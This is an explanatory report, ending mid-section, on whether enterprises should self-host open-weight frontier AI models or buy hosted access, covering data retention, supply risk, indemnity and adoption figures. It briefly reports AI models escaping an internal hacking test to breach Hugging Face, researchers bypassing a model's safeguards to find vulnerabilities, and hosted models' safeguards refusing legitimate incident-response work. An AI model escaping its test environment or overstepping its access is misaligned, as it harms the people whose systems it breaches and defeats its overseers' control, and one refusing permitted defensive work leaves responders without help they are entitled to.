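# Self-hosting an open-weight frontier-class AI model: security, control and access for enterprises

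## What it means to host an open-weight model yourself

Self-hosting an AI model means running it on hardware that a company owns, or rents and administers itself, instead of sending requests to the model's developer. Companies can do this only with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learned in training that together with its code determine what it outputs. The developer of a closed model or its cloud partners keep the weights, and customers reach the model over a network. During the first three years of the generative-AI boom, most companies picked the strongest closed model and sent everything to it, as Gillin (2026) recounts in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*.

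By late 2026 the best open-weight models were frontier-class, meaning they trailed the strongest publicly available models by no more than about a year in capability. Companies that had relied on outside providers by default now had to decide whether to host a model themselves. Some want to do so for control over their data and the model's behaviour. Others think a specialist provider runs a model more safely and for less money, and some object to the Chinese origin of most of the leading weights.

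### How a file of numbers produces an answer

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the billions or trillions of numbers that an algorithm adjusts during training until the system can predict text, as Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

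That size already reflects quantisation, which means storing weights with fewer bits to save memory. The 2.8 trillion weights would fill 5.6 terabytes at sixteen bits each, but at 1.56 terabytes they average about four and a half bits. Using even fewer bits can reduce accuracy, so a company that compresses a model further than its developer did has to test the result itself.

Most of the largest models are also mixture-of-experts models, which store many sub-networks and use only a few of them at a time. According to the Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026), its V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, of which 8 billion are active when the model processes input and 16 billion when it produces output. Using less than 3% of the model on any one piece of text reduces the computation needed. The server must still hold the whole model, so it can be expensive even if the model does little computation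 per word.

A model processes text as tokens, which are often parts of words. It takes in the tokens of a prompt, computes how likely each possible next token is, picks one, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete. Providers bill by the token. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

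An inference server is the software that loads the weights and runs this loop for many users at once. The two best known are vLLM and SGLang. DeepSeek's model card for the October update of V4.1-Flash gives one command to install vLLM and a second to load the model and open a local network address. The server accepts requests in the format of OpenAI's API (application programming interface, the way one program calls another), so a company can often switch an existing application to its own model by changing an address and a model name. Making the server fast and reliable for thousands of employees takes much more work.

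The server caches intermediate results for the text so far to avoid recomputing them. DeepSeek's design puts part of this cache on solid-state disks. Traces of a prompt can therefore remain on the machine that ran the model after it has answered, which affects who holds a company's data.

Fine-tuning means training a released model further on a company's own data, which produces a new set of weights. Demand for it is large. According to *How big is the open model economy today* (Lambert, 2026), Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for customers, serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day from models its customers have customised.

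### Why "open weight" is not "open source"

Open-source software comes with the source code needed to rebuild the program. For a model, the nearest equivalent would include the training code and enough information about the training data for outsiders to study how the model was made. Developers of open-weight models usually withhold these. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026, and none included the data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Some non-commercial developers do release more, and Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together.

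A company that has only a model's weights can run, test and fine-tune the model and keep it indefinitely, but it cannot rebuild the model or inspect its training data. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists auditability among the reasons organisations choose open weights and open source, but without the training data, a company can audit only the model's behaviour. Licences also vary, from DeepSeek's permissive MIT licence to Moonshot's own terms.

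### One request, four arrangements

Suppose a claims analyst at an insurer pastes a customer's medical letter into an internal chat tool and asks for a summary. The tool adds the insurer's standing instructions and sends everything to a model. These steps are the same wherever the model runs.

If the insurer buys access to a closed model, it sends the letter to the provider or its cloud partner. The provider checks the account, may screen the text for misuse, runs the model and returns the summary. How long the letter stays on the provider's machines depends on the contract. The insurer maintains only its own chat tool, and it has no say in whether the provider retires the model.

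Under managed inference, a third party runs an open-weight model and sells access to it. Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI specialise in this, and large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft offer it alongside closed models. The insurer still sends the letter to an outside company, but because the weights are public, it can switch hosts and keep using the same model.

That protection weakens when the host is also the developer. DeepSeek announced that from 14 September 2026 it would route every request for its V4-Pro model to V4.1-Flash until a successor was ready. API customers who had tested their work on V4-Pro would get a different model under the old name, while a company with a downloaded copy could keep using V4-Pro. A host can also run out of capacity. Krywko reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed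 its computers.

Self-hosting on rented machines keeps the letter inside the insurer's own cloud account. The insurer rents servers with accelerators (GPUs or similar chips that do the model's arithmetic), installs the inference server vLLM and downloads the weights. The cloud company maintains the building, the hardware and the layer of software directly above it. The insurer's staff handle everything above that layer, including urgent security fixes to vLLM. The cloud company can still suspend the account or decline to renew the rental.

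If the insurer owns the machines, the letter doesn't have to leave its network. Suitable hardware is on general sale. Dell's model catalogue, for example, lists a Dell server with Nvidia B300 accelerators as compatible with Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. The insurer is then also responsible for failed parts and spare capacity.

| Arrangement | Who holds the prompts | Who patches the software | Who filters misuse | Who can switch it off |
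|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model's API | The provider or its cloud partner | The provider | The provider; the company may add its own filters | The provider |
| Managed inference | The hosting firm | The hosting firm | The hosting firm, as far as it chooses to; the company may add its own filters | The hosting firm, though the company can move to another host |
| Self-hosting, rented machines | The company, on the cloud firm's hardware | The company, above the layer the cloud firm maintains | The company | The company; the cloud firm can withdraw the machines |
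| Self-hosting, owned machines | The company | The company | The company | The company |

Some safeguards against misuse come with the downloaded weights, because developers train models to refuse certain requests. The download doesn't include system-level safeguards, which are the filters, monitors and account checks that the provider runs around the model. Developers can also try to limit what a model learns. Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Yet the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored the model at 95% on a software-security test at its October launch, compared with 58% for Kimi K3, in figures that Franzen reproduces. A self-hosting company would be unwise to rely on the developer's precautions instead of running its own filters.

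### The leading models of late 2026

Kimi K3.1 Pro has the strongest claim to first place. It is a further-trained version of Kimi K3 with about 3 trillion parameters, and it can process one million tokens of text at a time, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Moonshot opened it to API customers on 23 October 2026 and put the weights on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in early November, as TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Artificial Analysis gave it 55 on its general index at launch, when the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no open-weight model had come so close to the top before.

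Kimi's nearest open-weight rivals are also Chinese. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September and an update, V4.1-Flash-1017, in October. The phone company Xiaomi makes MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Both companies' models cost less to use than Kimi. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, makes GLM 5.3 and a lighter Flash version. Alibaba's older Qwen family is still in use. In its breakdown of open-weight traffic from business customers, the data-platform company Databricks lists GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi models individually and groups the rest under "other".

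American developers offer a growing choice of open-weight models. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, lists Nvidia's models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma and Meta's Muse Glimmer, released in August 2026 after Meta sidelined its earlier Llama line. Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by a former OpenAI executive, released Inkling in July. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, saw Western open models "strike back" in October. OpenAI and Google still keep their most capable systems closed. Harman Kaur, chief technology officer of the software company Tanium, told Kulp that Inkling matched closed models on some tasks but the Chinese models "tend to perform better".

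### How common their use is

Published adoption figures seem to contradict one another. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs a gateway that passes requests from its customers' applications to many model providers, and it reports on that traffic each month.

| Month | Open-weight share of tokens on Vercel's gateway | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7% | no figure |
| April 2026 | 11% | under 4% |
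| June 2026 | 29% | under 4% |
| July 2026 | 36% | nearly 9% |
| August 2026 | 56% | 14% |

The April and June figures come from Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), and the July figures from its next edition. Gillin cites the December share, and Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026) gives both August figures. In October, heise online (2026) reported that the share of tokens had passed 70%.

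However, the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimates that three providers account for roughly 88% of production API use among US enterprises. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) repeats the estimate in an article by an employee of Reflection, an AI company that signed an open letter in favour of open weights.

The two counts cover different customers. Menlo's estimate covers US enterprises, whereas Vercel serves anyone who builds an application. Vercel traced DeepSeek's gains over Google in July to consumer-facing work such as personal assistants. Even on Vercel's gateway, only about one in eight enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in June, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

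They also appear to use different units. The newsletter writer kcalhoon gives Menlo's shares of spending as 40% for Anthropic, 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google, a total of 88%. Closed models received 86% of spending in Vercel's August data, so most of the contradiction disappears when both are measured in dollars. The match is this close partly by luck, since Menlo's estimate dates from 2025. The August shares also imply that a closed token cost almost eight times as much as an open-weight one on average. A few heavy users of a cheap model can greatly change the token shares. DeepSeek, for example, went from under 1% of Vercel's tokens in April to 22.6% in June.

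Databricks' index probably represents large organisations better, since it draws on more than 10,000 of them. *IA en entreprise* (Le Monde Informatique, 2026) reports that the open-weight share of tokens sent to models hosted by Databricks rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in early November. The share had reached about 33% in September, then levelled off while OpenAI was cutting its prices. This figure is also based on tokens, so it does not show how many companies have adopted the models.

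Interviews and surveys suggest that open-weight models are tried more often than they are adopted for regular use. Scott Likens of the consultancy PwC told Kulp in August that he did not yet see them "at scale" among clients, though Kulp found them more popular in heavily regulated industries. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. The production rate for open models was only slightly higher at large enterprises (57%) than at small companies (53%), according to figures published by Business Standard (2026). Users also switch models quickly. Most traffic on Vercel's gateway runs on models less than two months old, according to *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026). A self-hosting company that wanted to keep that pace would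 have to download, test and install a new model several times a year.

The traffic figures capture little self-hosting. A company running a model on its own servers does not need Vercel's gateway, and the Databricks share covers only models that Databricks hosts. Lambert calls all existing measures of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise" and says he has not seen the big cloud companies break down their usage by type of model. The recorded growth is therefore mostly in managed inference and in the Chinese developers' own APIs, and the number of companies that run a frontier-class model themselves is unknown.

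## The case for self-hosting: control over data, behaviour and supply

Advocates of self-hosting argue mainly that it gives a company control. When a company buys access to a model, the provider controls where the company's text goes, how the model behaves from month to month and whether it remains available. A company that runs the weights on its own machines decides these things itself. Advocates often add that open-weight models are cheaper, but the argument for control doesn't depend on price, since a bank or a hospital might willingly pay more to prevent outsiders from reading its data, changing its model or switching it off.

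### What the company controls

Data is the most common worry. Morgan (2026) heads Ollama, whose software runs open-weight models on a user's own machine. In *I'm the cofounder of the world’s largest platform to run open models*, he reports that business leaders ask him where their data goes, who can see it and how long anyone keeps it. He points out that coding agents and internal assistants now send models enormous amounts of source code, internal documents and customer details. Providers' terms vary and can change. For example, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of customer data with its Fable 5 model, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A company that runs a model on its own machines sets the retention period itself, including for cached traces of prompts.

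Self-hosting gives an enterprise control over a model's behaviour because the downloaded weights don't change. If an insurer keeps the same weights, server software and settings, the model will treat next year's claims as it treats today's, apart from random variation in how it picks tokens. With a hosted model, the provider can update the model, retire it or change the filters around it.

API providers routinely retire models. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company told developers on 23 November 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire from its API on 22 January 2027, after which requests to the model will fail. The 60 days between those dates are the minimum notice Anthropic promises. OpenAI warns developers that software relying on its models "may need occasional updates to keep working". A dated model name refers to the same version until that version retires, but an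 undated name can start pointing to a new model. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asks which model the undated name "gpt-5-mini" will point to after the August 2025 version shuts down.

Anthropic says it retires models because keeping old ones available is costly and complex. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also acknowledges that retirement has downsides for users who value a particular model. For a business, much of the burden is retesting, because a prompt that works well on one model may work badly on its successor.

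A company that runs a model on its own hardware controls its supply, because nobody can remotely disable the model. This appeals to companies that fear losing access, but critics of open weights consider it a danger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that increasingly capable open-weight models become harder to control because nobody can revoke or update the weights after release, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

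### Who makes the case and what they sell

A large part of the technology industry signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July that asks US policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The signatories write that customers don't want to "become locked into a single provider", and that open weights let organisations control their data and adapt models to their own needs. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". They concede that released weights carry "real and distinct risks", since modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

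The list of names grew quickly. *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) reported 25 names at publication, without OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The list reached 32 the same day, including OpenAI (Xinhua, *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*, 2026), and Google joined over the weekend. By 2 August it had 235 names (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Microsoft has since closed the list at more than 270.

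Many of the signatories profit when companies use open-weight models. Nvidia sells the accelerators, Dell sells servers, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out machines. Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI, which sell managed inference, also signed, so a signature was not a recommendation to self-host.

Ollama and Hugging Face have a more direct interest. Morgan's customer figures come from Ollama's own clients. He says 85% of Fortune 500 companies have Ollama installed on desktops, but that doesn't show that they run frontier-class models on company servers. Hugging Face has built its business around open models, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has spoken out against US policies that would restrict them.

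Anthropic earns its money from closed models and did not sign. In a separate reply, Amodei warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. Both sides have commercial interests, so the advocates' best evidence comes from two events of that summer.

### The shutdown of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities, and the US government learned of their report.

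At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic disabled both models for every customer because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. By several accounts, it was the first export control aimed at specific AI models instead of chips (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, 2026).

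Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. It later found through testing that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. The company does accept that a government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process, so its customers can't assume this interruption was the last.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations, but Fable 5 remained unavailable (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), nearly three weeks after the shutdown. Customers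 who used the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait a little longer.

Customers also lost some control over behaviour, because the restored service worked differently. Working with the government, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to the older Opus 4.8. A programmer who repeated a harmless request from early June could therefore get an answer from a weaker model in July.

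The damage to businesses was probably modest. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, too short for most companies to build much on it, and Anthropic's other models kept running. But the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned clients of interruptions where internal tools or sales platforms called the model, especially if they adopted the newest version automatically. The firm also advised companies to check customer commitments, data-handling restrictions and validation procedures before moving work to a substitute.

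Companies outside the United States have more reason to worry, because only foreign users would have lost the model if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. The US government also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

### When safeguards blocked the defenders

In July 2026 Hugging Face found that an AI agent had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The attack ran from 9 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. The company had reduced their usual refusals for an internal test of their hacking ability, and they had escaped from the test.

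Hugging Face's staff had to reconstruct the agent's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first used leading closed models through commercial APIs. This required submitting large volumes of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Fable had returned with its stricter classifier less than two weeks before the attack, but the classifier may not explain the refusals, since Opus also refused.

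The staff turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released by Z.ai in mid-June, and ran it on the company's own machines. With AI analysis, they finished in hours work that would usually have taken days. The attacker's data, and the credentials in it, never left the company.

Delangue drew a broad lesson from this, telling Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that "open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." When Nvidia launched an alliance for open models on 27 July, it similarly argued that defenders respond more slowly if they can't run advanced AI on their own infrastructure. In narrower written advice, Hugging Face told defenders to have a capable model "vetted and ready before an incident", and added that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

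The account of the refusals comes from Hugging Face, which has a stake in the story, but OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack with open models when the two companies made contact.

Closed providers can also reduce the problem. After the incident, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for security work, and on 7 August it opened two access tiers for approved defenders, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. A company that applies in advance may avoid being locked out without self-hosting. It would still need the provider's approval and have to send its logs to an outside company during an attack.

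### A standby model or a full move

Both cases support keeping a self-hosted model in reserve, but not moving all work in-house. Hugging Face needed GLM-5.2 for one investigation. Customers who lost Fable 5 could switch to Opus 4.8 or another provider's model the same evening. Even Morgan's success story, a financial-technology company, moved most of its engineering work to open models but kept closed ones for complex problems.

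For many companies, an account with a second closed provider would be the cheapest protection against losing the first. It helps little if a government restricts several providers at once, or if all of them filter the same kind of request. A self-hosted standby covers both situations, provided that someone maintains it. The company has to download the weights and test the model on its own tasks in advance, and it needs access to accelerators. Renting them during an outage could be difficult if many other customers are also looking for a substitute. Hugging Face had an unusual advantage here because working with models is its business. A company with less expertise could send a small share of everyday work through the standby to find faults before an emergency.

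The case for a full move is stronger where the need for control is constant. A model switched on twice a year is of little use to a hospital that refuses to send patient records outside, or to a manufacturer that wants an unchanged model in a product for a decade. But even Morgan says such customers can use a trusted provider, in a region their compliance staff have approved, instead of hosting the model themselves. He writes that "either way, the company chooses where its data goes". Keeping data in-house also doesn't make it safe. The July intruder, for example, reached datasets and credentials on Hugging Face's own infrastructure.

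A company that hosts its own model still depends on suppliers, although these dependencies take effect more slowly than a remote shutdown. Accelerators fail, and the company has to buy replacements from a small number of chipmakers. The inference server needs security fixes from its developers. The model's developer can't repair downloaded weights remotely, just as it can't revoke them, so the company has to wait for the next release and install it to get a better model.

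That release may not come. Meta sidelined its Llama models, so a company that had standardised on them had to switch to another family to keep up. Governments could also restrict open models. In July the Trump administration was weighing a ban on open-source models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*, and Willison reads the open letter as an attempt to head off such restrictions. A ban might stop only new releases, or it might also limit how a company uses the copies it already has. If only new releases stopped, the company could keep using its old model indefinitely, while competitors using closed models moved to newer ones every few months.

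## The case for letting a provider run the model

A company that buys access to a closed model can usually switch to a newer one without installing anything, although it still has to retest its prompts. Supporters of buying access argue that a provider can take over most of the other work. Running a large model requires hardware, engineers and security staff all year round, and a provider can spread their cost over many customers.

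Senior Executive's *The Hidden Costs of Open-Weight AI Every Exec Must Know* (2026) collects the views of a panel of executives on running such models. Rishi Katdare of Amazon Web Services says open-weight models move costs rather than remove them, and asks who will patch the software, secure the data and "prove it is still safe six months from now". David Obasiolu, a security consultant, calls talent the hidden cost because engineers who can do this well are scarce. But Lynn Comp, who heads Intel's AI centre, set up a private AI agent on workstation-like hardware without much trouble, and wonders how far vendors exaggerate the difficulty. Intel sells chips for such machines and Amazon Web Services sells hosting, so neither Comp nor Katdare is neutral. A personal assistant is also much easier to run than a service for thousands of employees.

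### What the customer gets

Falconer (2026), an executive at the data-software company Confluent, argues in *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better* that customers of the leading closed models pay for "a near-guaranteed level of performance" that they don't have to build themselves. They also get a security team that patches the inference servers and watches them for intruders. A company that hosts its own model needs its own staff to do this, including at night and during holidays.

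Abuse monitoring can protect the customer as well as the public. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some attempts to misuse AI models involved credentials stolen from enterprise customers, and that such theft is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. If a thief used an employee's key to a self-hosted model, the enterprise would have to detect the misuse itself.

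Providers also supply some of the controls that auditors look for. Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise* advertises a single place for administrators to grant access and revoke it when employees leave. Eligible customers can add logs that show when Anthropic's staff opened their data.

Uptime is a weaker part of the offer. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic provides its services "as is" and "as available" and expressly declines to promise uninterrupted use. It may suspend a customer's access because of an attack, a legal prohibition or a "material increase in the cost of providing the Services", and it accepts no liability for the resulting losses. A customer that needs guaranteed uptime has to negotiate for it. Still, a provider with spare machines may be more reliable in practice than a company with one server and no backup.

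### Training, retention and location

Both leading closed providers rule out training on business customers' data by default. Anthropic's terms state that it "may not train models on Customer Content from Services", although customers can opt in through a separate programme. Since 1 March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on data sent to its API unless the customer has agreed.

By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these may contain prompts and responses. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to prevent harm. Approved customers can choose zero data retention, under which OpenAI doesn't keep prompts or responses after processing a request.

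OpenAI's zero retention has exceptions. Files that a customer uploads for later use stay on OpenAI's systems until someone deletes them, and encrypted traces of a prompt can stay in a server's cache for up to 24 hours. OpenAI also keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material. It can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for a particular model if it gives written notice in advance.

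Anthropic did something similar to a whole group of customers in June 2026, when it introduced its 30-day retention rule with Fable 5. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the rule covers prompts and outputs on its most capable models, including for organisations that had arranged zero retention. The July version of its *Service Specific Terms* states that the rule "supersedes" earlier retention commitments. Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. By default, its employees can't read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in controlled cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

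Competition and complaints soon softened the policy. On 19 August OpenAI announced a rival approach in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Its Private Safety Processing looks for misuse across related requests while the text stays on infrastructure the customer controls, and OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. Axios contrasted this with Anthropic's requirement for data logs in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

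About two weeks later, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which can store the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes the change to pushback from enterprises. The headline slightly overstates the change, because only eligible customers received zero retention while they waited for the new system. Anthropic had consulted every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important, and few other customers have that much bargaining power.

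The new system can also return some work to the customer by sending alerts straight to its staff. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm's security team now has an alert queue to handle. A company that chose a provider because it had few security staff of its own may prefer to leave this option off.

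A provider can store data in one place and run the model in another. OpenAI offers both storage and processing in the United States and Europe (the European Economic Area and Switzerland), and for a few models in the United Arab Emirates. In Britain, Canada, Japan, India and several other countries it offers only storage, so a British insurer could keep its stored data in Britain while OpenAI processed a customer's medical letter abroad. Regional service costs 10% more for eligible models released since 5 March 2026, and it doesn't cover account details, billing records or usage statistics. When customers buy Anthropic's models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, any retained text stays with the cloud company.

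### Indemnity and the limits of a contract

Anthropic promises to defend paying customers against claims that their authorised use of its models, or the models' output, infringes intellectual property, and to pay any resulting judgment or settlement. This promise, called an indemnity, also covers claims about the data Anthropic used for training. That matters because courts are still deciding when developers may train on copyrighted work, and customers can't inspect the training data.

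Anthropic's indemnity doesn't cover claims to the extent that they arise from the customer's own inputs, from changes to the output or from combining the output with other companies' technology. It also excludes infringement that the customer should have known about and test versions of Anthropic's services. OpenAI makes a comparable promise about output in its *Service terms*, which it updated on 13 November 2026. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, counts six exclusions from that promise, including cases where the customer disabled safety features.

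The law firm Cooley warns in *Unlocking the Weights* that companies hosting an open-weight model may have no indemnity, either for infringement or for harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory output. Customers who buy access on Anthropic's standard terms are indemnified only for intellectual property claims. If the model misreads a medical letter and an insurer wrongly rejects a claim, the insurer is responsible wherever the model ran. Customers must also defend Anthropic against claims over the data they submit.

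For most other losses, Anthropic limits its liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the insurer pays $200,000 a year and a leak at the provider costs it $5 million, the insurer could recover at most $200,000, and nothing for lost business, unless it had negotiated better terms or the law overrode the limit. Indemnity payments are exempt from this cap, so the customer has better protection against a copyright suit than against a data leak.

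A provider's promise to delete data doesn't technically prevent it from keeping the data. The customer usually can't check that a prompt has been erased, and if the provider breaks the contract, the customer has only a legal claim after the damage. Encrypting stored data with the customer's own keys gives stronger protection, because the provider's staff can't open the saved copy without them. However, the provider's machines still have to process the text to answer the request, so better storage rules do little for a company that objects to any outside processing.

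### Managed inference as a middle course

Managed inference keeps two advantages of open weights, the choice of model and the low price, while a specialist runs the hardware. Falconer considers it the realistic option for most enterprises. He compares it to open-source software, where many organisations pay for a managed service even though the code is free.

Companies can also buy access to Kimi K3 through a cloud provider they already use, rather than through Moonshot's own API. In July 2026 the model became available through Fireworks on Microsoft's Foundry platform (TechNode, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry*, 2026). Microsoft handles purchasing, user identity, billing and governance, and Fireworks supplies the inference software and dedicated capacity.

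The customer's prompts still reach a third party, and an arrangement like this one gives the customer two suppliers to vet. Cooley notes that managed providers may offer contractual protection, support and established security controls. A buyer should check what the indemnity covers, because the host didn't train the model and may not want to accept liability for the training data. The host's contract also determines how long the customer's data is kept and where.

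Because the weights are public, a company can start with a provider while its usage is small and buy hardware once it knows how much it needs. The Foundry service accepts requests in the same format as vLLM, so the application may need few changes after the move. The company would have to keep its own copy of any fine-tuned weights, and its contract would have to let it export them.

### When the provider is the target

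A provider that serves many companies is an attractive target. In October 2026 a security start-up called Cathedral showed that outsiders could get into the business systems of Anthropic, one of the largest providers. Cathedral, founded only months earlier by former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency, was testing Anthropic's defences under a programme that lets outside researchers look for flaws and report them.

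Cathedral's AI agents got into Anthropic's systems within 12 hours through weaknesses in commercial software that Anthropic and other companies use for administration and sales. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and Slack messages about advanced models (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The exposed systems also held business contact details for some customers and partners, and basic user account records, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which draws on The Washington Post.

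Anthropic says the intruders did not reach customers' prompts, the models' answers, source code or model weights. It also says Cathedral spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the outside products. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the company has found no evidence that anyone else exploited the flaws. Anthropic disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix.

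Cathedral calls this a wake-up call for US companies, while Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national-security implications and not disclosing everything it did. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report for The Washington Post. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, although many companies struggle with the same risk.

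Most importantly for customers, Anthropic says their conversations with the model stayed out of reach. But Cathedral says it deliberately kept its access to data to a minimum. A hostile intruder would not have held back, and might have used the stolen messages or contact details to prepare a second attack. Earlier in 2026, unauthorised people had gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, also through a third party, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*.

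Self-hosting wouldn't remove this kind of weakness, because a company that runs its own model still buys sales, personnel and administration software. Self-hosting would keep the company's prompts out of a store that holds many other companies' data, but the company would have to defend its own servers and might not detect an intruder on the same day.

### Which companies should buy access

Buying access suits companies with low or uneven demand. An insurer may need far more computing power in the week after a storm than in the rest of the year. If it pays by the token, its bill falls when the claims stop, whereas accelerators it owns cost almost as much when they are idle. A firm with a two-person security team is also poorly suited to self-hosting, even with steady demand, because those two people would have to respond to every urgent flaw in the inference server.

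Obasiolu suggests that other companies ask whether they can name what they would gain from owning the model, such as protection for sensitive data or lower costs at scale. He says those that can should "budget for a platform team, not a download", and he thinks a managed API is cheaper for those that can't.

Supporters of buying access concede part of the case for control. Falconer would make an exception for companies whose core business is AI and that have the scale and expertise to run it. He also accepts that healthcare, legal and financial firms often can't send data to an outside API, and that a vendor can't take away weights a company already holds. Anthropic acknowledges that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found its 30-day retention rule difficult to work with.

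## The case against running Chinese-developed weights

Some critics accept self-hosting but object to Chinese models, which include most of the strongest open-weight ones. They think a company should reject such a model because of its origin, even if it is cheap, works well and runs on American servers. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party make this case in *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a 50-page report published on 20 November 2026.

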